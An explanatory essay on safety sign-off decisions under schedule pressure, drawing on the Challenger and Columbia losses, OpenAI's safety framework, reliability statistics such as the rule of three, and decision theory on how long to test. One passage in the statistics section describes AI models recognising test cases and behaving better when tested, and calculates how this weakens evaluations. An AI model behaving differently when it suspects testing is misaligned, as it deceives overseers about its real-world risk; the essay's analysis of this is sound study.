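# Short testing periods, executive pressure and the decision to sign off a device as safe

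## What a safety sign-off decides and how a trial can be too short

A safety sign-off is the recorded decision, by a named person or body, that a device is safe enough to use or release. The device may be an aircraft, a vaccine, a submersible, a government website or an AI model. Before the decision, staff run a trial, which is a set of tests with a given length, number of cases and conditions. A dispute arises when staff think the trial is too short to support a sign-off but their leaders want to keep to the planned date. Sometimes the leaders prevail, as they did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In other cases the release is delayed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by OpenAI, reports that the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

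Whoever signs off a device as safe makes a factual judgement and a value judgement. The factual judgement covers how likely the device is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and how well the trial supports those estimates. The value judgement is whether that much risk is acceptable given what the device is for and who will face it. Engineers call the danger that remains after all the safeguards the residual risk, and a sign-off never certifies that this risk is zero. *MIL-STD-882D*, a US Department of Defense system-safety standard that a newer edition has since replaced, required programmes to report the residual risk to the appropriate authority and obtain its acceptance.

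The distinction matters when a leader disagrees with the staff. A leader who accepts their estimate of the risk may still think the benefit is worth it, which is a disagreement about values. If the leader thinks the estimate is too pessimistic, the disagreement is about facts, and the people who ran the tests usually know more about those. Staff who object that a trial was too short are also making a claim about facts, namely that nobody yet knows whether the device is safe. This objection is awkward to press because they may have no evidence that the device is dangerous.

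### Who takes part

Four parties have a stake in the decision: the staff who test the device, the person who signs, the executive who sets the date, and the people who will be harmed if the device fails. One person can hold two of these roles, and organisations differ considerably in how far they separate them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who tests, reviews and approves AI models that could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test the model and report on what it can do. If it is dangerous enough to need safeguards, they also report on how well those work. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release. The chief executive, who runs the business seeking the release,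 then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, or designates someone else to do so. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the advisers have no power to "filibuster".

Those were the roles as of April 2025, and they may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In November OpenAI still listed the advisory group and the board committee among the bodies that may review its safety decisions.

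NASA, the US space agency, keeps the roles further apart. Its "technical authorities" are officials for engineering, safety and health, and according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* their funding comes from outside the programmes they judge. If one of them disagrees with a programme manager, the question goes up both chains of command one level at a time, as far as the agency's Administrator if necessary. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which explain an older version of the rules, describe a stronger protection for requirements that the technical authorities set themselves. Their direction on such a requirement binds the programme, and the manager must either accept it or ask for a higher-level review.

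The people a device puts at risk seldom take part in the decision to sign it off. US military procurement is a partial exception. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, reproduces the current standard, which requires a "user representative" to formally concur before anyone accepts a risk in the two gravest classes, serious and high. Slides published by NDIA (2015), the US defence industry's association, explain that operators and maintainers will face the danger, rather than the officials buying the system. However, the representative is a command or an agency, so the mechanic who works beside the machine is represented only indirectly. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent for users or the public, though its advisory group may choose to seek the opinion of outside experts.

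### Override and burden of proof

An override is a decision to proceed by someone with authority over the staff who advised against it. It need not break any rule. OpenAI's framework, for example, explicitly lets the leadership reject its advisers' recommendations. Under NASA's older rule, a programme manager could not override the technical authorities on their own requirements, but the Administrator, who ranked above both, could decide either way. An override is not always a mistake, because someone has to make the final decision and cautious staff can be wrong.

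An override requires a voiced objection. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* define a dissenting opinion as a disagreement that the individual considers important enough to warrant review by higher management, and the individual must specifically ask for the dissent to go on record. NASA has since renamed the procedure, and its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) distinguishes "formal dissent" from the informal kind that may precede it. An engineer who complains informally and then signs has not formally dissented, and the files will show a unanimous decision.

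The burden of proof falls either on those who say the device is safe or on those who say it is not. After a long, well-designed trial, it may matter little who bears it, because the evidence points one way. After a short trial, it can decide the outcome, because neither side can prove much. Thin evidence stops the release if the builders must show that the device is safe, but allows it if the objectors must show that the device is dangerous. Two companies can therefore read identical data correctly and still reach opposite decisions.

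OpenAI has proposed that AI developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company presents this as an aim and concedes that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

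### Why "no failure was seen" differs from "it is safe"

Most trials that reach the signing stage have gone well, so the signatory usually has failure-free evidence, meaning a run of tests or hours of use in which nobody saw a failure. There are two gaps in the inference from this evidence to the conclusion that the device is safe.

A short trial may include too few uses to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a device fails at random, on average once in every 1,000 uses. It has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-use trial without a failure. A device that fails once in every 10,000 uses has about a 99% chance. Testers should expect a clean result from either device, so the trial barely helps them tell the two apart.

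The other gap concerns the tested conditions, meaning the circumstances in which testers tried the device. A clean record is evidence that the device is safe in those conditions. To sign it off for use in other conditions, the signatory also has to argue that they resemble the tested ones, because the record alone doesn't establish this.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew on 1 February 2003 shows how a record of successful flights can mislead an organisation. Foam struck the shuttle 81.9 seconds into the flight, and foam had come loose on earlier flights too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) opens its chapter on the parallels with Challenger with the question of why NASA kept flying with a known problem. Part of the answer appears in the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, published by the news site Space.com. Under pressure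 to maintain the flight schedule, managers increasingly accepted components that performed below specification, on the grounds that such deviations had not spoiled earlier flights. But surviving one foam strike shows only that a shuttle can survive foam of that size hitting that spot at that speed. A later strike may fall outside those conditions, even though people call both events foam strikes.

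AI testing has a similar problem. Testers try to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, but they may miss one because their methods, which keep improving after the release, are not yet good enough. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound on what it may do in real use.

### Four meanings of "too short"

Staff who say a trial is too short may be making any of four complaints, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

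The simplest way a trial can be too short is that it has too few cases, or too few hours, to reveal a rare failure. If a hospital tries a new infusion pump on 200 patients, it will probably miss a fault that stops the pump for one patient in 5,000. More of the same testing helps in this case, but the amount needed can be far more than anyone had planned.

A long trial can also miss the conditions of real use. Suppose a manufacturer flies a delivery drone for 3,000 hours in summer, then sells it to a town where ice forms on the rotors every November. A week of testing in January might be enough to fill the gap, while another 3,000 summer hours would add almost nothing. Staff often loosely call such a trial "too short" because the cold-weather tests are the ones that get cut when time is limited. The tested conditions can also go out of date after sign-off. For example, OpenAI says the existing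 safety reports for an AI model may no longer reasonably apply when the company lets customers train the model further, publishes its inner numerical settings for anyone to run, or adds significant new features.

Delayed harm appears only some time after exposure or first use. A six-month trial of a new hip joint would miss metal that the joint begins to shed into the surrounding tissue in the fourth year, even if the trial enrolled ten times as many patients. Testers can make up for the missing time only with a substitute, such as a machine that wears the joint down faster or an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the later damage, and each substitute needs its own evidence. The US military standard that AcqNotes quotes allows for late discoveries by requiring a new acceptance decision when field data show that a risk is higher or lower than people had recognised.

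Finally, a trial can include enough tests but leave no time to interpret the results. For example, the engineers of a new railway might finish their last braking test on Thursday night with 400 unexplained warnings in the log, and a minister might open the line on Friday morning. More tests would make the problem worse by adding to the results nobody has read. The engineers need time between the last test and the signature, but that time is easy to cut because outsiders see nothing happening. Frequent releases also shorten it. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it was deploying better models more often than before and so needed automated tests that could keep pace, with slower "deep dives" by experts from time to time to check the automated results.

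The complaints can overlap, as when a harm is both rare and late, but they are worth separating because a leader who hears only "too short" may offer the wrong concession. For example, two more weeks of summer flying would be a costly delay and still wouldn't test the device in icy conditions.

### Where the pressure comes from

A public launch date is the most familiar source of pressure. Once a leader has announced a date, a delay is far more visible than a missing test. In Columbia's case, the deadline came from a related project, the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the goal of completing a section of the station on time encouraged managers to keep flying after a significant foam strike only months before the accident. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), Space.com's summary of the findings, lists schedule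 alongside politics, budgets and managerial complacency. Complacency is not a pressure, but an organisation that has stopped worrying can also sign too early.

Pressure from rivals is different because no one inside the organisation controls their timetable. OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anews reports that it cited this disadvantage as a reason for industry-wide standards. OpenAI's own rules allow it to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

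Money is harder to isolate because it drives most launch dates and rivalries. It also directly affects safety work. By Constantin's account, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models requires about 20 per cent more computing. Whether commercial motives have distorted the company's decisions is now a matter for a court. California has sued OpenAI, and *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, published by ITPro, quotes the attorney general's allegation that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

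The other pressures usually reach the person who signs through a superior's order, which is also the only pressure that leaves a clear trace. If staff can guess what the order would be, they may shorten the trial or soften the report themselves, without anyone overruling them.

Pressure can still be legitimate. Patients are harmed when they go without a drug they need, and an old machine that stays in service while engineers test its successor keeps failing at the old rate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, cite new treatments and better defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building. They also argue that competition encourages progress and limits the concentration of power. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but delay does postpone benefits like the ones they name.

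Another argument for release is that some problems can only be discovered in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that theory and laboratory work will not predict every problem with AI, so developers must also test systems in the real world. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, countered in Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully dealt with it. A staged release tries to address both points by replacing one large sign-off with several smaller ones. The developer gives the device to a small group, studies the results and only then widens access. OpenAI now requires a safety review before its own employees can use a model that has been in research, and another before release to outsiders. A fault that appears within days will probably be found while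 few people are exposed, but delayed harm can go unnoticed through every stage.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have studied whether pressure of this sort leads to worse decisions in several ways. Probability theory and decision theory give exact answers about what a trial of a given size can establish and when another week of testing is worthwhile, as long as their assumptions hold, but they don't cover how people behave in the meeting. The richest material on that comes from official inquiries, which can compel documents and witnesses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two shuttle losses, traced both to years of earlier decisions by politicians, managers and engineers, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes. But inquiries begin with a disaster, and a reckless sign-off that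 turned out well rarely leads to one. Experimenters can avoid that bias by imposing a deadline or an order on only some participants, which isolates the effect of the pressure, though the volunteers usually know that nobody will die. Statistics on large numbers of real approvals involve real stakes and can show whether devices approved close to a deadline cause more trouble later, but those devices may have differed from the rest to begin with. Staff surveys are the most likely way to find pressure that never led to an override, but their results depend on who answers and what respondents will admit about a document they signed.

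## Statistical theory: how much a trial without failures proves

A trial without failures sets an upper limit on how often a device fails, and the limit depends on how many uses the trial included. The limit holds if the tested uses are independent of one another and representative of real ones, and if the device stays the same afterwards.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a device fails on each use with the same probability p. It gets through one use with probability 1 − p, and through n uses in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a bad device can be lucky, so testers have to decide how much luck they will allow for. By convention they reject any value of p that would produce a clean trial less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

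(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three. After 100 uses without a failure, the limit is about 3%, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000.

The same equation, solved for n, gives the length of trial that a target requires. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 use in 10,000 fails (p = 0.0001) takes 29,956 uses without a failure, and 99% confidence takes 46,050. If one use fails, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the trial needs roughly 47,400 uses in total, with no second failure, to meet the original target at 95% confidence.

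"95% confidence" means that a device which fails too often has at most a one in twenty chance of passing a trial of this length. It does not mean that this device has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

The rule will also sometimes hold up a device that is safe enough. A device that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 29,956 uses without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Staff who insist on the rule are placing the burden of proof on the builders.

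### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

For a device that runs continuously, the trial is measured in hours instead of uses. If the failure rate is constant and the device runs for t hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/t failures an hour. Showing that a device fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one unit.

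Engineers do set targets like this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in civil airliners, although the rule did not count software faults. The target is less extreme than it looks, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

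In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, about 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

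Testers normally repair faults as they find them, so they might try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

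Testing reveals frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times longer. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in around 5,000 years of running.

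Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by another route. They imagined an assessor with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this assessor, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the assessor can therefore give even odds that the program will run for another thousand without one. To give even odds for a billion hours, the assessor would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

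The problem appears even when the target is far less strict than one in a billion. In a 2016 study for RAND, a US research organisation, Kalra and Paddock examined how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, report that the study's benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years, during which the developer could not change the software. Cars that were twice as safe as human drivers would still have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death.

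Engineers disagree about what follows from these results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe respected practitioners who would stop using failure probabilities for design faults, because demanding unobtainable numbers wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others had used the 1993 argument to defend certifying aircraft software by its development process, because nobody could demonstrate the number anyway. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They see a benefit in calculating how limited the grounds for confidence in a flight control system are before it enters service, since the limits exist whether or not anyone works them out.

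Butler and Finelli deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated trials possible, which helps most with devices that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system handling one input a day could be tested to the one-in-a-billion level in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot shorten its trials this way.

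### What earlier evidence adds

Most people who sign off a device already know how the team worked, how similar products have behaved and what the analysis of the design found. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with the results of a trial. The assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then raises the probabilities of the rates that fit the results and lowers the others.

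Confidence in a device can come entirely from a generous prior rather than from the test results. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers have time for a thousand. They can reach the target only if they more or less believed it would be met before they began, and a leader with a launch date has an obvious motive to believe that.

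Conservative Bayesian inference limits this freedom. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence can support, then calculates the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a device fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, when the requirement is once in 10,000, and who has no further opinion. The worst-case prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where a device that misses the requirement is most likely to pass the tests.

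The assessor starts at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the device. Each clean use multiplies the odds by 0.99999/0.9999, because the better device is slightly more likely to produce it. The odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95%, after about 20,500 clean uses. An assessor whose earlier evidence supported only 10% confidence would need about 57,000. These totals are not strictly comparable with the 29,956 of the rule of three, since they are based on belief about one device and the rule is based on how often a bad device would pass the trial. Still, the quality of earlier evidence, such as design records, can change the number of tests needed by thousands.

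An assessor who treats weak evidence pessimistically needs far more testing to justify confidence in a device. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free uses would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. A conventional prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely requires 4,602. When they kept only three facts from that prior and filled in the rest pessimistically, the number rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000. The tenfold gap is partly due to the assessor's low initial confidence, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the device failed less than once in 10,000 uses. Someone signing off a real device would usually have stronger initial grounds for confidence.

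### When more clean tests stop helping

The reasoning so far assumes that each test gives the device a new chance to fail. But similar tests can be positively correlated, meaning that a device that passes one is more likely to pass the others. In the extreme case, a device that passes one test passes them all, so a device that fails with probability p has a probability of 1 − p of passing the whole trial, however long it is. If p is 1 in 10,000, the device has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

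Doubt about whether test results are independent can make a long run without failures less convincing than a shorter one. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) considered assessors who mostly trusted the tests but allowed a 5% chance that the results were positively correlated. As failure-free results accumulated, the assessors' conservative confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

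A simplified calculation shows why. In it, the assessor from the previous example sees a 75% chance that the device fails once in 100,000 uses. The assessor also sees a 24% chance that it fails once in 10,000 uses and will fail at that rate in the tests, and a 1% chance that it is equally bad but has faults the tests cannot reveal.

| Clean uses | Confidence that the device meets the requirement |
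|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 96% |
| 55,000 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At first, results without failures make it less likely that the device is a bad one that would fail in the tests. As they accumulate, they become hard to explain even if the device is good. A device that fails only once in 100,000 uses, for example, should fail about ten times in a million. Tests that cannot find the faults are the only explanation that never becomes less likely.

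That can happen in several ways. The test cases may be easier than real use, or their generator may never produce the inputs that cause failures. The test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output was correct, may also be faulty, so that failures occur and nobody records them. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that these doubts had become more important because simulation had made it easy to run many tests, and the number of tests was no longer the main limit.

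The fall to 0.3% also depends on a pessimistic assumption about the good device, that it is never better than 1 in 100,000. If the 75% applies instead to a device with no faults at all, confidence never falls, but levels off at about 98.7%. Further clean tests cannot raise it, because a perfect device and a useless test produce the same record. Salako and Zhao found this pattern for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough to be free of faults. They do not think it reasonable to expect a self-driving car to be fault-free.

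In their paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao show that an early failure followed by a very long run without failures can eventually bring confidence close to certainty, because the early failure proves that the tests can catch some faults. Testers could get part of this reassurance by planting a known fault and checking that the oracle detects it, though this wouldn't show that the other test cases are hard enough.

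In some situations, no amount of further testing will help. If assessors think the tests are at least as likely to be correlated as the device is to be very reliable, and the trial then produces a few isolated failures, their conservative confidence stays at zero however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad found similar cases with independent tests, where even an infinite number of successes after a single failure cannot make up for some combinations of weak prior evidence and an ambitious target. Assessors in this position need better evidence of another kind, so it is a mistake for staff to ask for more testing.

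### How the assumptions fail in practice

A trial that leaves out some conditions of real use cannot show that the failure rate is lower than the share of use that takes place in those conditions. If a delivery drone tested only in summer will meet ice on 2% of its flights, the trial cannot rule out a failure on every icy flight. However long it runs, it therefore cannot show that the failure rate across all flights is below 2%. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another.

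Delayed harm reduces n, because a patient counts as a completed test only once the harm has had time to appear. If 30,000 people receive a vaccine and doctors see no harm in two months of follow-up, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate of harms that appear within two months. For a harm that takes a year to appear, n is zero. Adding up hours across many units has the same weakness. Ten thousand pumps that each run for an hour supply 10,000 hours of evidence about random faults and almost none about wear.

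After a late design change, the device on sale is no longer the one that passed the test. Most models of software repair assume that a fix works, or at worst does nothing. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only direct evidence against this is another long run without failures. Many testers would repair the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is stricter to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the conventional prior described above, one failure then raises the required total from 4,602 uses to 9,229. This method still assumes that the repair did no harm. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model of correlated tests does not cover updates that add or remove faults either.

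AI models can break the assumption of representative tests in a way that machines cannot. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test cases differ from real use in exactly the respect that matters. The cost is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, and suppose that it never misbehaves on those. A model that fails with probability p in real use then fails with probability (1 − r)p in the trial, and the 95% limit becomes

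3 / ((1 − r)n)

If the model recognises 90% of the cases, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure instead of 30,000. At 99% it takes 3 million, and at 100% no number is enough. Testers also have to estimate this share, r, which is difficult if the model does not reveal which cases it has recognised. The evidence may be weaker than the formula suggests, because tests of the most dangerous behaviour tend to involve contrived situations, which are probably the easiest to recognise. Running more of these tests would not change r.

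AI also poses a problem of scale, because a model may answer far more prompts in use than in testing. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 100,000 test prompts and then answers 100 million prompts a day. The trial limits the rate of harmful answers to about 3 in 100,000, so there could still be 3,000 on the first day. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other evidence should give the model only about a 0.1% chance of getting through that day without a harmful answer. To do better from a small trial, testers have to extrapolate. For example, they might estimate how close the model came to a harmful answer on each prompt and use the most worrying cases to predict what would happen with more users. This uses more information than a count of failures, but Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, since a projection that fits the failure rates testers can observe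 may be wrong about rates too low to observe.

### What can stand in for the missing hours

Builders reply that nobody relies on tests alone. An engineer can also analyse the design, add backup systems and release the device in stages, all of which supply evidence that a count of failure-free hours leaves out.

Design analysis works best when engineers plan for it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that a reliability calculation is manageable only if it involves few interacting parts and their failures affect one another in simple ways. Builders can also make a structure stronger than it needs to be, or change a trusted design a little at a time. These methods help less with software, which has no clear equivalent of a safety margin because a program that survives a heavy load may still fail on one unusual combination of inputs.

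Mathematical proof goes further, since it can show that a program matches its specification. But a proof may contain an error, and it covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may omit the cause of an accident. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, so an assessor could not say how much confidence to place in a proof.

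A good record with earlier products is weak evidence that the next one will meet a strict reliability target. If a company's method has succeeded ten times in ten attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the probability that the eleventh product will meet its target is 11/12. The remaining one in twelve chance of missing it is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

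Redundancy could shorten testing the most, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Butler and Finelli consider a system that votes on the outputs of three versions of a program, each written by a separate team. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, but testers could measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time.

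Separate teams can still make the same mistakes, however. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Backups still improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests. Testing cannot easily measure the difference. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, testers could watch for 100 years and probably see none.

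At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the main software-based protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a simpler hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report the product of the two, one in 10 million, as the figure for the protection system as a whole. Testing could plausibly support each target separately, but the combined figure also depends on an argument that the two systems will not fail together. Making the backup very different from the main system strengthens that argument. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a two-channel design for which any engineer could do the calculation. One channel is so simple that it may contain no faults, so the assessor can multiply the other channel's failure rate by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. Assessors usually estimate that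 chance by analysing the design.

Staged release collects the missing hours from real use, which is more representative than any laboratory test as long as the first users resemble the later ones. The formula for an assessor without prior evidence shows how quickly a developer can expand. The assessor should expect an even chance of at least one failure in a stage with as many uses as all the earlier stages together, and a 10 in 11 chance in a stage ten times that size.

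Early users carry the risk that the trial did not rule out. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might enter service under a less demanding requirement at first, but they say someone should then defend this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, without claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

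## Decision theory: when it pays to stop testing, and for whom

A signatory can use statistics to judge how much a trial has proved, but needs decision theory to judge whether more proof would be worth the wait. Another month of testing is worthwhile only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the losses caused by the delay. Economists call the expected benefit of a test the value of information.

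In decision theory, a test has value only if its result could change what somebody does. If a chief executive intends to launch regardless of what the engineers find, more testing only delays the launch. Staff who want more time therefore need to establish which results would stop the release, or at least lead to changes in the device.

### What another month of testing is worth

Suppose a device has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would do harm worth 100. If the flaw is there, each month of testing has a 50% chance of finding it, and the engineers can then fix it for free. Each month of delay costs 1.

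Releasing the device untested has an expected cost of 5, which is 5% of 100. One month of testing halves the expected harm to 2.5 and adds 1 for the delay, making 3.5. In general, the expected cost of m months of testing is

5 × (½)ᵐ + m

The combined loss from testing and expected harm is 3.25 after two months and 3.625 after three, so two months is best. The second month of testing adds 1 to the total but prevents 1.25 of expected harm, while the third would add another 1 and prevent only 0.625. Testing for two months still leaves a 1.25% chance of releasing a flawed device.

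The same answer follows from the tester's beliefs. If nobody finds the flaw in the first month, the chance that it exists falls from 5% to about 2.6%. After a second such month, it falls to 1.3%. Another month of testing is worth its cost only while that chance is above 2%, because at 2% the expected benefit equals the cost (2% × 50% × 100 = 1).

If the engineers cannot fix the flaw, the test is useful only if the firm would cancel the release on finding it. If the device is expected to bring benefits worth 20, cancelling a flawed one saves 80, and the first month of testing is worth 2 instead of 2.5. If the benefits were worth 150, releasing even a device with a known flaw would be better than cancelling it, so the test would be worth nothing.

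When harm is delayed, the first months of a trial can look like a waste. Suppose the flaw shows only in the third month of wear, when testers are certain to see it. The expected cost is 5 if the device is released at once, 6 after one month of testing, 7 after two and 3 after three. A leader who looks only one month ahead would release the device at once, because another month of testing raises the expected cost. Backward induction, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes for medical trials, avoids this mistake. The planner starts from the last date on which testing could end, works out the best decision for each possible result, and then does the same for each earlier date in turn.

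### Who bears the harm and who bears the delay

So far the calculation has added everyone's costs together. The person deciding may bear only some of these costs, and will then prefer a different length of trial. The table gives the expected cost to four parties of the original device, whose flaw the engineers can fix.

| Months of testing | Everyone together | Firm that bears a fifth of the harm | Firm that bears all the harm but loses 3 a month to a rival | Official who is blamed for all the harm but bears a fifth of the delay |
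|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **1** | **5** | 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | **3.25** | 2.25 | 7.25 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 3.625 | 3.125 | 9.625 | 1.225 |
| 4 | 4.313 | 4.063 | 12.313 | **1.113** |
| 5 | 5.156 | 5.031 | 15.156 | 1.156 |

Both firms release at once, and neither has miscalculated. The first would have to bear at least 40% of the harm for one month of testing to be worth the cost, and at least 80% for two months. The second already pays for the harm, so requiring it to pay would not change its decision.

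Some of the second firm's loss from delay is its rival's gain, so society loses less than the firm does. If 2 of the 3 are sales that the rival gains, delay costs society only 1 a month, and two months of testing is still best. That changes if the rival's product is more dangerous, because customers who switch face a greater risk. A firm that believes this has a respectable argument for hurrying, but firms can easily believe it without good evidence.

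The official makes the opposite mistake and tests for four months, which makes the total loss across everyone 4.313 instead of 3.25. Staff who are held responsible for accidents but not for missed launch dates have a similar incentive to test for too long.

### When the applicant decides how long to test

In many organisations, the people who pay for the tests are not the people who approve the product. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) starts from a problem that Abraham Wald solved in 1945 for one person who does both. In Wald's solution, that person keeps testing while the probability that the product is good lies between two limits, then approves it at the upper limit or rejects it at the lower one.

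Henry and Ottaviani split this person into an applicant and an approver. The applicant pays for the research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver pays nothing for the research, gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and cannot reverse an approval. Both start with the same beliefs, see the same results, and prefer any benefit sooner.

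Suppose an approver gains 1 by approving a good product and loses 9 by approving a bad one. The approver breaks even when the product has a 90% chance of being good. If the applicant can apply only once and the approver must answer yes or no, the applicant stops testing as soon as the chance reaches 90%, because further testing could only put the approval at risk. A launch meeting on the eve of an announced release is similar, because the person signing off has no time to ask for another test.

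An approver who can ask for more evidence will hold out for more than 90% confidence that a product is good. Approval then takes more testing, so the applicant gives up sooner on doubtful products, some of which are good. If the approver instead commits in advance to a more lenient standard, applicants will do more research because approval is within reach, and both sides will be better off.

The best arrangement for society depends on the cost of research and delay. If both were free, an approver who committed to a standard would get every decision right, but an applicant in control would get too many bad products approved. When the costs are high enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better by leaving the applicant in control. The approver asks for too much evidence because it does not pay for the research or share the applicant's gain from approval.

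This case for lighter control depends on the approver seeing the evidence. Henry and Ottaviani note that the applicant can keep the results private without changing the outcome, as long as it can prove what it discloses and the approver knows how long the research lasted. Without knowing the duration, the approver cannot tell a short, successful trial from the most favorable part of a long one.

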